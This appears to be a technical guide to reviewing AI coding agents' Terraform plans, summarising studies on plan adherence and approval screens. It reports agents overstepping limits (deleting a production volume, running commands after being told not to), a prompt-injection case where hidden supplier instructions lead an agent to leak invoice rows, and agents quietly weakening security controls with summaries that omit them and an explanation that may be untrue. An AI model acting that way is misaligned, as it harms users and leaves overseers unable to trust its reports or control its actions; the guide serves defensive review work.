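In *From Plan to Action* (April 2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs. They used SWE-agent with four models. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and test the repair. The researchers also tried seven variations, including removing the plan, dropping or adding a phase, changing the order, and repeating the plan every five steps.

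They scored each run from 0 to 1 on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together.

Suppose an agent finds the right file, edits it and submits the result without testing it. It has carried out two of the four phases, so coverage and order are both 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, which sounds moderately good even though the agent skipped every test.

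These are the average scores when the agent received the standard plan with regular reminders, counting only runs that fixed the bug:

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Devstral-small did almost everything in the plan but also did work that wasn't in it. The DeepSeek models added little but skipped some of the plan's phases. A reviewer who relied on the plan would have been wrong about what all four models did.

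Removing a phase from the plan didn't reliably stop the agent from doing it. When the researchers removed the bug-reproducing test from the plan, Devstral-small often wrote one anyway. In its successful runs under that plan, only about half (0.53) of the kinds of work it did were in the plan. When told to edit the code before writing the test, it still tended to write the test first. The researchers think models fall back on habits from their training when a plan conflicts with those habits.

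Some departures from the plan were sensible. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't ask for, and GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs. Two of the models tended to succeed more often when they followed the plan more closely, but this was not reliably true of the other two, so it would be a mistake to treat every departure as a fault. Every model fixed more bugs with reminders, so they are worth using, although they clearly improved adherence only for DeepSeek-V3. Adherence fell by an average of 13% on a harder set of tasks.

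The experiment tests the developers' assumption only indirectly. Its plan was a general method in the agent's standing instructions, whereas a developer approves a specific list of changes, which an agent may follow more closely. The models were also small or old by late 2026. On the other hand, the scoring is lenient for security purposes. Editing code counts as one phase whatever the edit does, so an agent could score a perfect 1 while removing a login check.

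The reviewer has to compare the diff with the plan after the work is done. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends asking the agent for a completion report that separates the checks it ran from the checks it only described, and then inspecting the evidence. The reviewer can use that report to decide where to look in the diff.

### When every step is acceptable but the result is not

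Watching each step as it happens doesn't solve the problem either, because a harmful result can come from steps that look harmless one at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a paper from November, illustrate this with invoices:

1. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's auditor the totals only.
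2. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, because a supplier's note contains hidden instructions to do so.
3. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Someone who sees only the third step, sending the file, has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends what the user wanted to withhold. Access rules can fail in the same way. One change might let the reporting team read the payroll table, and another, a week later, might add contractors to that team, which would let them read the table too.

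Hossain and colleagues propose asking people to approve the consequence instead of the single step. Their screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It then shows the combined effect, which in this case is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each statement links to supporting records, which a separate program makes from the agent's tool calls rather than from the agent's own description. The screen doesn't label the action as forbidden, and the reviewer still has to decide whether to allow it.

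The researchers tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
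| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals further, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The new screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. This is disappointing because the design was meant for hidden connections between steps.

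Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were unsafe. A team can still act on the clearest finding by putting the original restriction and the relevant history next to the approval button.

The researchers also let the recording program block actions automatically. Across 120 runs containing an attack, this cut the number in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Automatic blocking therefore looks more promising than the new screen, but it needs a written restriction to enforce and a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers hid part of the record, the program's detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

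At PocketOS, a statement that the volume held the production database might have stopped the deletion if someone had seen it, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway, with no approval screen in between.

### Tying the approval to what runs

Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the exact action reviewed, and check again if its details change afterwards. They cite Wang (2026) on coding agents in which the action a person approves can differ from the one that runs.

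For infrastructure, a saved Terraform plan provides most of what is needed, as long as nobody swaps the file and it isn't out of date. A deployment script that the agent can't edit can check both:

1. When the reviewer approves the plan, the script records a fingerprint of the plan file and another of the state file. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that any edit produces a different code.
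2. Before applying the plan, the script calculates both fingerprints again and stops if either has changed.
3. It then computes a fresh plan and stops if the list of actions differs from the approved one. This catches changes that someone made directly in the cloud account, which leave the state file as it was.
4. If everything matches, the script applies the saved file. The agent never runs the apply step itself.

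Approvals should also expire. Suppose a plan opens a database to the report server's address, and before anyone applies the plan, the company retires that server and gives its address to another machine. The plan file, the state file and the list of actions may all stay the same, but the plan would now let the wrong machine in. A time limit of a day or so reduces this risk.

The agent should come back for a new review if it needs a system, credential, permission or deletion that the approved plan doesn't name. At PocketOS, the production volume, the domain token and the deletion would each have required a new review. Reviewers can check extra tests or a renamed variable in the final diff, since asking them about every small departure would bring back approval fatigue.

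Repeated reviews can also be tiring. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread all of the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Showing only the differences between the approved version and the new one would save much of that reading.

### Approving a plan can also change the agent's permissions

In Claude Code, a person who approves a plan also chooses how closely to supervise the agent as it carries the plan out. Anthropic's documentation describes options to approve the plan and start in auto mode, approve it and accept edits, or approve it and review each edit manually. Each option ends plan mode and switches the session to the chosen mode. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes on the plan can easily pick an option without considering how much freedom it gives the agent.

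The mode that accepts edits also runs certain commands inside the project folder without asking, including those that delete, move and copy files, according to Soldani, who checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026. Soldani warns that approving a plan doesn't permit the agent to carry it out by whatever method it chooses. Reviewing each edit manually is safer when a plan affects a security control, provided there are few enough edits for someone to read them properly.

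Plan mode can fail before approval too. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor agent deleted files and ran commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how plan mode enforced its limits. Crane was collecting evidence against Cursor, but the general point is sound. Software enforces the limits of plan mode, and if that software fails, the agent can still use its credentials.

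### Permissions that match the plan

The rule about new reviews depends on the agent recognising that it is leaving the plan, and the agent at PocketOS believed it was deleting something in staging. Permissions limit the agent whether or not it recognises this. An agent approved to fix a fault in staging needs to read staging logs, edit staging settings and perhaps restart a staging service. If the PocketOS agent had had only those permissions, its request to delete a production volume would have failed. It would then have had to report the problem, and Crane would have seen the proposed deletion before it happened.

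Railway now recommends a way of connecting agents that comes close to this. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The resulting tokens are short-lived and aren't stored in a file where an agent could find them months later. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

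A team also has to deal with credentials that are already on the machine. Claude Code has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command can read and which sites it can contact. Soldani explains that the sandbox covers most shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading files, which follow separate permission rules. To hide a folder of credentials, a team therefore has to block it in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules.

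Blocking a list of known secret files wouldn't have protected Crane, who didn't know his domain token was dangerous. It's safer to block everything outside the project folder and keep tokens out of that folder.

Rules that forbid an action can also fail to block it. Soldani writes that on a personal machine without company-managed settings, an installed mod (an add-on that runs inside Claude Code) can approve an action that a rule forbids. This is a good reason for a company to manage these settings centrally.

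Narrow permissions take work to set up, and an agent that has them will stop more often to ask for help, so broad access is tempting. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest path through Railway's own process led to a token with more access than the job required. The reviewer can ask for the list of permissions along with the plan and refuse any permission that no step needs. Having the credential expire when the work is finished also keeps the next agent from using it.

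## A worked review of a plan that changes four security controls

Suppose the finance team of an online shop wants a nightly sales report. A developer asks an agent to build a reporting service that reads the orders database, and to tidy the names and tags of nearby resources. The agent edits the Terraform files and produces a plan with 40 changes (31 creations, 7 updates and 2 deletions). It writes in its summary that the plan "adds the reporting service and tidies network and access settings". The company, its staff and the plan are invented, but the file format, the AWS rules and the tools are real.

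Four of the changes weaken a security control. One opens the database's firewall to every address on the internet. Another removes the requirement for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) from a policy that protects customer data. The other two delete an audit log and switch off the database's deletion protection. The summary is true, since these are network and access settings, but nobody could learn about the four changes from it.

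### What the plan ought to contain

The reviewer, who didn't ask for the change, reads the developer's request before the agent's summary and writes down what to expect:

- about 30 new resources, all for the reporting service
- one new route into the orders database, from the reporting service only
- a few edited names and tags
- no deletions, and no change to what existing staff can do

Anything in the plan that doesn't match a line on this list needs an explanation, because agents often edit things outside the request, and reviewers who have only the request in mind miss those edits. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures. Reviewers can leave the agent's summary until later because a good one is persuasive. OWASP's list of the top ten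 risks for AI agents (2025) includes polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions.

The reviewer then lists the controls that protect the database and its data, using the owners' records and the live system rather than anything the agent wrote.

| Control | What it should ensure | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Database firewall | Only machines on the shop's main network can connect | Ines, network |
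| Multi-factor rule on customer exports | A stolen access key isn't enough to read the files | Tomas, identity |
| Audit log | Requests to AWS and reads of export files leave a record | Ruth, security operations |
| Deletion protection | Nobody can delete the database in one step | Omar, databases |
| Nightly backup | The shop can restore yesterday's orders | Omar, databases |

The plan doesn't change the backup, but the reviewer doesn't know that yet. A list made after reading the plan would tend to include only the controls the plan mentions.

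### The right account and the right state file

A plan that looks correct can still destroy something if it targets the wrong system, as happened with Grigorev's state file. The reviewer therefore has the deployment job run `aws sts get-caller-identity`, which shows which AWS account its credentials belong to, just before computing the plan. The reviewer also checks that nobody used the `-target` or `-refresh=false` options.

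The command `terraform show -json tfplan` converts a saved plan to JSON, a structured text format. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the output includes a `prior_state` section, which lists the resources as Terraform understands them before the change. The reviewer finds the orders database there and compares its full AWS identifier, which contains the account number, with the one in the AWS control panel. If they match, Terraform is working on the live database, and every change to it deserves production-level care.

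Three other fields are worth a glance. If `errored` is true, planning failed partway. If `complete` is false, Terraform will probably need at least one more round of changes, which this plan doesn't show. The `resource_drift` section lists differences between Terraform's record and the real system. Suppose Ines had blocked a suspicious network by hand over the weekend. The Terraform files wouldn't include the block, so Terraform could propose to remove it, and the removal might look like part of the agent's tidying. If a control appears in this section, it's worth finding out who changed it by hand and why.

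### Reading the computed changes

Here are the four control changes in the JSON, cut down to the fields that matter:

```
"address": "aws_security_group.orders_db"
"actions": ["update"]
"before":  {"ingress": [{"from_port": 5432, "cidr_blocks": ["10.0.0.0/16"]}]}
"after":   {"ingress": [{"from_port": 5432, "cidr_blocks": ["0.0.0.0/0"]}]}

"address": "aws_iam_policy.export_readers"
"actions": ["update"]
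"before":  {"policy": "{\"Statement\":[{\"Action\":\"s3:GetObject\",
            \"Condition\":{\"Bool\":{\"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent\":\"true\"}},
            \"Effect\":\"Allow\",\"Resource\":\"arn:aws:s3:::orders-exports/*\"}]}"}
"after":   {"policy": "{\"Statement\":[{\"Action\":\"s3:GetObject\",
            \"Effect\":\"Allow\",\"Resource\":\"arn:aws:s3:::orders-exports/*\"}]}"}

"address": "aws_cloudtrail.audit"
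"actions": ["delete"]
"before":  {"name": "audit", "enable_logging": true}
"after":   null
"action_reason": "delete_because_no_resource_config"

"address": "aws_db_instance.orders"
"actions": ["update"]
"before":  {"deletion_protection": true}
"after":   {"deletion_protection": false}
```

An update keeps the object and changes some of its settings. A delete removes the object, so it has no `after` value. The reason code on the audit log means Terraform found no block describing the log in the text files, so the reviewer knows that the agent removed that block.

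Terraform can't make some edits to an existing object, so it replaces the object instead. A replacement can lose data even when the edit strengthens security. To turn on disk encryption for an existing AWS database, for example, Terraform would delete the database and create a new one, which starts empty unless the files tell AWS to restore a copy. The JSON shows a replacement as two actions, `["delete", "create"]` or the reverse, and the `replace_paths` field identifies the setting responsible. Terraform's one-line total counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so one of the "2 to destroy" could be a replaced database. This plan contains no replacements.

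HashiCorp suggests searching the actions for "delete" because the search finds replacements too. This works well for finding objects that Terraform will remove. In this plan it finds two, the audit log and an old web address record that nothing uses. The changes to the firewall, the multi-factor rule and the deletion protection are all updates, so a reviewer who read only the search results would miss three of the four problems. It is better to read all seven updates and both deletions in full before turning to the 31 creations.

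The multi-factor change is the hardest to notice because Terraform stores an AWS access policy as a single string full of backslashes, as in the sample plan in Styra's *Evaluate your First Terraform Plan*. A real policy may run to thousands of characters on one line. The reviewer should have a program unpack the old and new strings and compare them field by field.

### Values that Terraform doesn't know yet

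One of the creations needs care for a different reason. It gives the reporting job permission to write to a storage bucket that doesn't exist yet:

```
"address": "aws_iam_role_policy.report_job"
"actions": ["create"]
"before":  null
"after":   {"name": "report-job"}
"after_unknown": {"id": true, "policy": true}
```

The policy's text includes the bucket's ID, which AWS will assign only when Terraform creates the bucket. Because one part is unknown, Terraform leaves the whole text out of `after`. Someone who reads only that field will think the policy is empty. The `after_unknown` field indicates that the policy will have contents that the plan can't show.

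One reason to split the plan is to let the reviewer see the policy's full text, which appears in a second plan computed after the bucket is created. The reviewer could instead read the policy in the Terraform file, where the agent wrote it with a placeholder for the ID, but that is less safe.

### How much wider is the firewall?

An IPv4 address has 32 bits. The range `10.0.0.0/16` fixes the first 16 and leaves the other 16 free, so it contains 2¹⁶ = 65,536 addresses. `0.0.0.0/0` fixes none, so it contains all 2³² = 4,294,967,296. The new rule therefore admits 2³² ÷ 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many addresses as the old one.

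Strangers on the internet can connect only if the database also has a public address. If it doesn't, the new rule exposes it only to other networks that have a route to it, such as a supplier's. But then the missing address is the only thing keeping the internet out, and someone could approve adding one next month, believing the firewall still blocks outside connections.

Similarly, switching off deletion protection doesn't delete anything by itself, but if someone later encrypts the disk, AWS will no longer refuse to delete the old database during the replacement.

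### Deleting a line can give people more access

Deleting lines from an AWS access policy often grants permissions, though people tend to read the deletion as taking them away. AWS explains that it refuses every request by default (except those from the account's root user), allows a request if a policy allows it, and still refuses it if any applicable policy explicitly denies it. The effect of deleting a line therefore depends on whether the line allowed or denied requests.

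| Deleted from the policy | Effect on access |
|---|---|
| A statement that allows something | Narrower or unchanged |
| A condition on that permission | Wider |
| A statement that denies something | Wider, if another statement allows it |
| A condition on that denial | Narrower, because the denial now always applies |
| A permissions boundary (a cap on what a user's policies can grant) | May be wider |

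In the invented plan, the condition let a user read customer exports only if they had signed in with multi-factor authentication. According to AWS's *Secure API access with MFA*, a request made with a long-term access key never carries proof of that sign-in, so the old policy refused it. Under the new policy, anyone who finds such a key in an old file can download the exports.

Changing one word can do the same damage. Some teams write the rule as a denial that refuses a request if multi-factor authentication is absent. AWS's *Amazon EC2*, an example policy for virtual servers, uses a test called `BoolIfExists` for this and warns against plain `Bool`. With `Bool`, AWS looks for a field set to "false", but a request made with a long-term key doesn't have the field, so the denial doesn't apply and the request goes through. An agent that shortened `BoolIfExists` to `Bool` as a simplification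 would remove the protection for requests made with long-term keys, where it is most needed.

### Letting a program compare the two policies

AWS has a tool for this comparison, IAM Access Analyzer. Its check for new access takes an old and a new version of a policy and reports whether the new one permits anything the old one didn't. The `before` and `after` strings in the plan are exactly the two inputs it needs:

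```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY \
  --existing-policy-document file://before.json \
  --new-policy-document file://after.json
```

The check should return FAIL for the export policy. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes nearly the same case, in which a new policy allows the same two actions as the old one but omits a condition, and the check returns FAIL.

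AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the check translates both policies into logical statements and uses mathematical solvers to look for a request that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. A scanner, by contrast, searches for suspicious patterns. In the rare cases where the check can't reach an answer, it reports a failure, so a pass is strong evidence that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Each run costs a fee and reports only one failing statement, so the reviewer has to repeat the check after each correction.

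A correct change can fail the check. The reporting job needs some new access, and any policy that grants it will fail a comparison with one that doesn't. The check also doesn't show whether Tomas wants staff to have the access, and it will pass a policy that removes access people need for their work.

The check considers only the two policies it receives. Suppose an agent deletes a separate policy whose only statement is a denial. That policy never granted anything, so comparing it with an empty one would show no new access, even though users may now be able to do what it forbade. AWS gives the same warning about removing a permissions boundary. A reviewer should treat either deletion as widening access, whatever the check reports. The check also can't compare access that depends on which AWS account or organisation a request comes from.

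Unknown values can also keep a policy from being checked. PyPI's *IAM Policy Validator for Terraform* describes an AWS tool that runs these checks on a whole Terraform plan. If a policy refers to a bucket that doesn't exist yet, as the reporting job's policy does, the tool reports that it found no policy. It signals success when it has no findings, so an automated pipeline could easily count an unchecked policy as safe. The reviewer should compare the number of policies in the plan with the number the tool checked.

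### Sending each change to its owner

Nobody should have to remember to ask Ines about firewalls. A program can read the plan and hold it until the right person answers. In plain pseudocode, the rule could be:

```
for each change in the plan:
    skip it if its only action is "no-op" or "read"

    owner = Ines    if the type starts with "aws_security_group"

or "aws_vpc_security_group"
            Tomas   if the type starts with "aws_iam_"
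            Ruth    if the type starts with "aws_cloudtrail"
            Omar    if the type starts with "aws_db_"
            nobody  if its only action is "create"
            Dana    otherwise

    if the change has an owner:
        block the apply step until that owner approves
        show them the address, actions, before, after and after_unknown
        hide any value marked as sensitive
```

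Dana, the reviewer on duty, gets any update or deletion that no one else owns. In this plan that means the four edited tags and the unused web address record. Without that line, a change to a type of control nobody had thought of would run without review. The rule lets most creations pass, which is a weakness because a new storage bucket can be public from the start. A team should add such types to the rule as it thinks of them. Hiding sensitive values matters because the JSON may contain passwords, which the rule would otherwise send to everyone on the list.

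Atlantis, an open-source tool that runs Terraform from pull requests, can enforce a rule like this. *Conftest Policy Checking* explains that a failed policy blocks the apply step until one of the policy's owners approves. A team can require several approvals and can stop the author of a pull request from approving it. But if the agent opened the pull request under its own account, the agent is the author, and the developer who gave it the task might still be able to approve, so the team should exclude that developer as well.

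By default, Atlantis discards these approvals whenever someone computes a new plan. An optional setting keeps them as long as the policy's output contains nothing new. If the output is only "firewall rule changed", the agent could widen the range after Ines approves a narrow one, and her approval would still count because the output is the same. Including the old and new values in the output prevents this.

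Routing can fail without warning. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS sets who must review changes to which files, and OWASP recommends using it for sensitive ones. Cloud Posse's *A built-in CODEOWNERS validator* (2026) notes that if someone misspells a team's name, GitHub drops that reviewer without a warning. (Cloud Posse sells a tool that checks for this.) Similarly, in Atlantis, plans that people start by hand skip the policy check under one common permission setting. A team should test its routing by proposing a harmless change to each control and checking whether the owner is notified. The agent must not be able to edit the rule or the list of owners.

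### What the owners say

The reviewer sends each owner the before and after values with a specific question, and asks the agent why it made each change.

Ines explains that the reporting service runs on a separate network, so the old firewall rule would indeed have blocked it. But the service uses only the range `10.1.4.0/24`, which has 256 addresses. Adding that range to the old rule raises the number of permitted addresses from 65,536 to 65,792.

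Tomas finds a real problem behind his change too. The agent had attached the staff's export policy to the reporting job, one of the 31 creations. The job runs under a role, and the temporary credentials that AWS issues for a role carry no information about multi-factor authentication, so AWS refused every read. Deleting the condition made the job work but also removed the protection for everyone else. Tomas wants the job to have its own policy, limited to the files it needs, and the staff's policy to stay as it is.

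Ruth says her team plans to retire this audit log because a company-wide log has covered the account since October. But the new log doesn't yet record who reads the export files, so she wants to keep the old one until it does.

Omar cannot think of a reason to switch off deletion protection. When he asks, the agent says that it copied the settings from a test database. That may not be what happened, but he refuses the change either way.

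### One negative test for each control

Each owner's answer is based on what a control should do, so the team needs to test that the control still does it. In a test copy built from the same Terraform files, someone tries a forbidden action for each control, then a permitted one to check that the test itself works.

| Control | Must fail | Must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Connect to the database from a network outside the permitted ranges | Connect from the reporting service |
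| Multi-factor rule | Read a dummy export file with only an access key | Read it as the same user after a multi-factor sign-in |
| Audit log | Stop the log using the agent's credentials | Change a tag, then find that change in the log's own storage |
| Deletion protection | Delete the test database using an account that has permission to delete it | Turn protection off on a disposable copy, then delete that copy |

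The tester has to make sure that the control being tested causes the refusal. A connection attempt from a machine with no route to the database will fail even if the firewall is wide open, so the test machine needs a working route. If the tester has no permission to delete databases, AWS will refuse the request even if deletion protection is off.

A tester could conclude that the audit log works when the agent has deleted it. AWS keeps the last 90 days of administrative events for every account, even one without its own audit log, so a tester who changes a tag can find the change in that history even if the log is gone. The tester has to look for the change in the storage bucket where this log writes its files.

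AWS can also check whether the agent's credentials could stop the log, without anyone trying it. A second check in Access Analyzer takes a policy and a list of forbidden actions. If the list includes `cloudtrail:StopLogging` and `cloudtrail:DeleteTrail`, the check fails when the policy grants either one. It covers one policy at a time, so the reviewer has to run it on each policy that applies to the agent.

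OWASP advises people to write security-critical tests by hand and not to accept an agent's own tests as evidence. This is safer for controls like these, which need only a few short tests. If an agent writes them, the team should first run them against a deliberately weakened copy of the control, as with the account lockout.

### Splitting the plan

The reviewer now reads the agent's summary for the first time. It mentions none of the four changes, so the reviewer notes that and refuses the plan as it stands. Most of the work is sound, though, and refusing all of it until the arguments are over would give everyone a reason to avoid the next review. The agent divides the work as follows:

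| Part | Contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 29 creations, 4 updates to tags, 1 deletion of the unused web address record | Approve after the owners check the new firewall rules and roles |
| Second plan, computed after the first has run | The reporting job's own policy, now with its full text, and the narrower firewall range | Approve after Tomas and Ines read it |
| Dropped | The staff's export policy attached to the job, its lost multi-factor condition, and the switched-off deletion protection | Refuse |
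| Postponed | Deletion of the audit log | Separate plan once the new log records file reads |

This accounts for all 40 changes: 34 in the first plan, 2 in the second, 3 refused and 1 postponed. The agent also has to restore the lines it removed from the Terraform files. Otherwise the next plan, perhaps one for an unrelated job, will include the same changes again.

The script that applies the saved plans needs its own permissions. Since August, a free AWS tool has been able to draft them from a Terraform plan, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026). It identifies the resources the plan creates, reads, updates or deletes and writes a matching policy for people to refine. The reviewer should run it on the approved plans, because a policy drafted from the original plan would presumably include permission to delete the audit log.

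The written record can be short, but it should include the reasons. OWASP recommends recording which developer approved each change made with AI, along with the tool and the model version. For the firewall, the entry might read:

> I refused 0.0.0.0/0. I approved adding 10.1.4.0/24 on port 5432 because the reporting service runs only in that subnet. The pull request records the agent and model version. This approval needs another review if the service moves. Ines, 4 December

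The last sentence is the most useful one a year later, when somebody wonders whether the range is still needed.

### Undoing the change, and checking it afterwards

Before anyone applies the plan, the reviewer writes down how to undo it. OWASP's *Infrastructure as Code Security Cheatsheet* recommends tracking every change to the files with enough information to reverse it. Restoring the old files isn't enough, because nothing changes in AWS until someone applies them. Terraform must also compute a new plan for the reversal, based on the system as it is at that time, so the reviewer can preview that plan only on a test copy.

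Restoring a control protects the shop only from that moment on. If the original plan had run for a day, closing the firewall again wouldn't have recovered anything a stranger had copied, and might not have cut off connections already open. A new audit log wouldn't have contained the missing day's file reads. This is why the reviewer checks these changes carefully before the apply step, even though most infrastructure changes are easy to reverse.

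After the first plan runs, the deployment job computes another plan from the same files. It should list no changes. If it lists any, either the apply step didn't finish or something else is changing the system. The team then checks the controls on the live system, since the test copy may differ from it. The connection test and the dummy file are safe to use in production. Nobody should try to delete the live database to test its deletion protection, so Omar reads the setting in the AWS control panel instead. The team repeats these checks after the second plan runs, when Ines also confirms that the report has reached the database from its own network.

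Finally, someone removes the temporary permissions and watches the audit log for a day or two. A burst of refused requests from the reporting job would show that its policy is too narrow. The team should discover this before the agent does and proposes another shortcut.

### When a lighter review is enough

Few plans need all this. The four tag edits could have gone through with a quick look from Dana, and asking four owners to approve tags would teach them to approve without reading. A lighter review is reasonable when a plan:

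- deletes and replaces nothing that holds data or protects it
- changes no firewall rule, access policy, log, backup or protection setting
- has no unknown values in those fields
- affects a system that the team can rebuild without losing anything important

A program can check the first three conditions, and organisations already use programs this way. The Ministry of Justice's *OPA Auto Approve* describes a British government service, still in progress, that checks Terraform plans against written rules so that it can automatically approve some pull requests. Developers at the delivery company DoorDash used to wait for the security team even to update a firewall rule, but HashiCorp's *Terraform Code Reviews* reports that predefined rules now check each pull request there. This suits firewall changes because applying a rule such as "never open a database to the whole internet" needs no judgement.

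The rules need testing as much as any control does. The ministry and many other teams use Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for checking data against rules. The rules in its *Terraform* tutorial score each plan and approve it automatically if the score is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch access policies. A new autoscaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10 points, and a new server adds 1.

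Suppose the shop had copied that rule, and the 31 creations included one autoscaling group and two servers. The original plan would have scored 12, and the rule would have approved it without human review. The tutorial gives no weight to firewalls, databases or audit logs, so opening the firewall, switching off deletion protection and deleting the log would have added nothing to the score. Its test for access policies matches only a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`, but the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_policy`, so it would also have missed the lost multi-factor condition. The rule is a teaching example that its makers expect people to adapt, but a team that copies it should first test it on a plan like this one to see whether it flags the changes.

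### A one-page checklist

**Before opening the plan**

1. Read the request and write down the changes it should need.
2. List the controls near those changes, with their owners.
3. Confirm the account, the state file and the command that produced the plan.

**Reading the plan**

4. Check `errored`, `complete` and `resource_drift`.
5. Read every update, deletion and replacement in full, then the creations.
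6. Look in `after_unknown` for values that the plan can't show yet.
7. For each control, ask who could do something afterwards that they can't do now.
8. Run the new-access check on each changed policy, and look separately for deleted denials and boundaries.
9. Read the agent's summary last and note what it leaves out.

**Deciding**

10. Get an answer from each control owner, who shouldn't be the person who requested the change.
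11. Separate the control changes from the rest. Refuse, narrow, postpone or justify each one.
12. Write down how to undo the change and what undoing it won't bring back.
13. Record who approved what, and why.

**Running it**

14. Apply only the saved plan, with permissions that cover nothing else.
15. Compute a new plan and confirm that it lists no changes.
16. Try the forbidden actions that are safe to try, and confirm that the permitted ones still work.
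17. Remove the temporary permissions.
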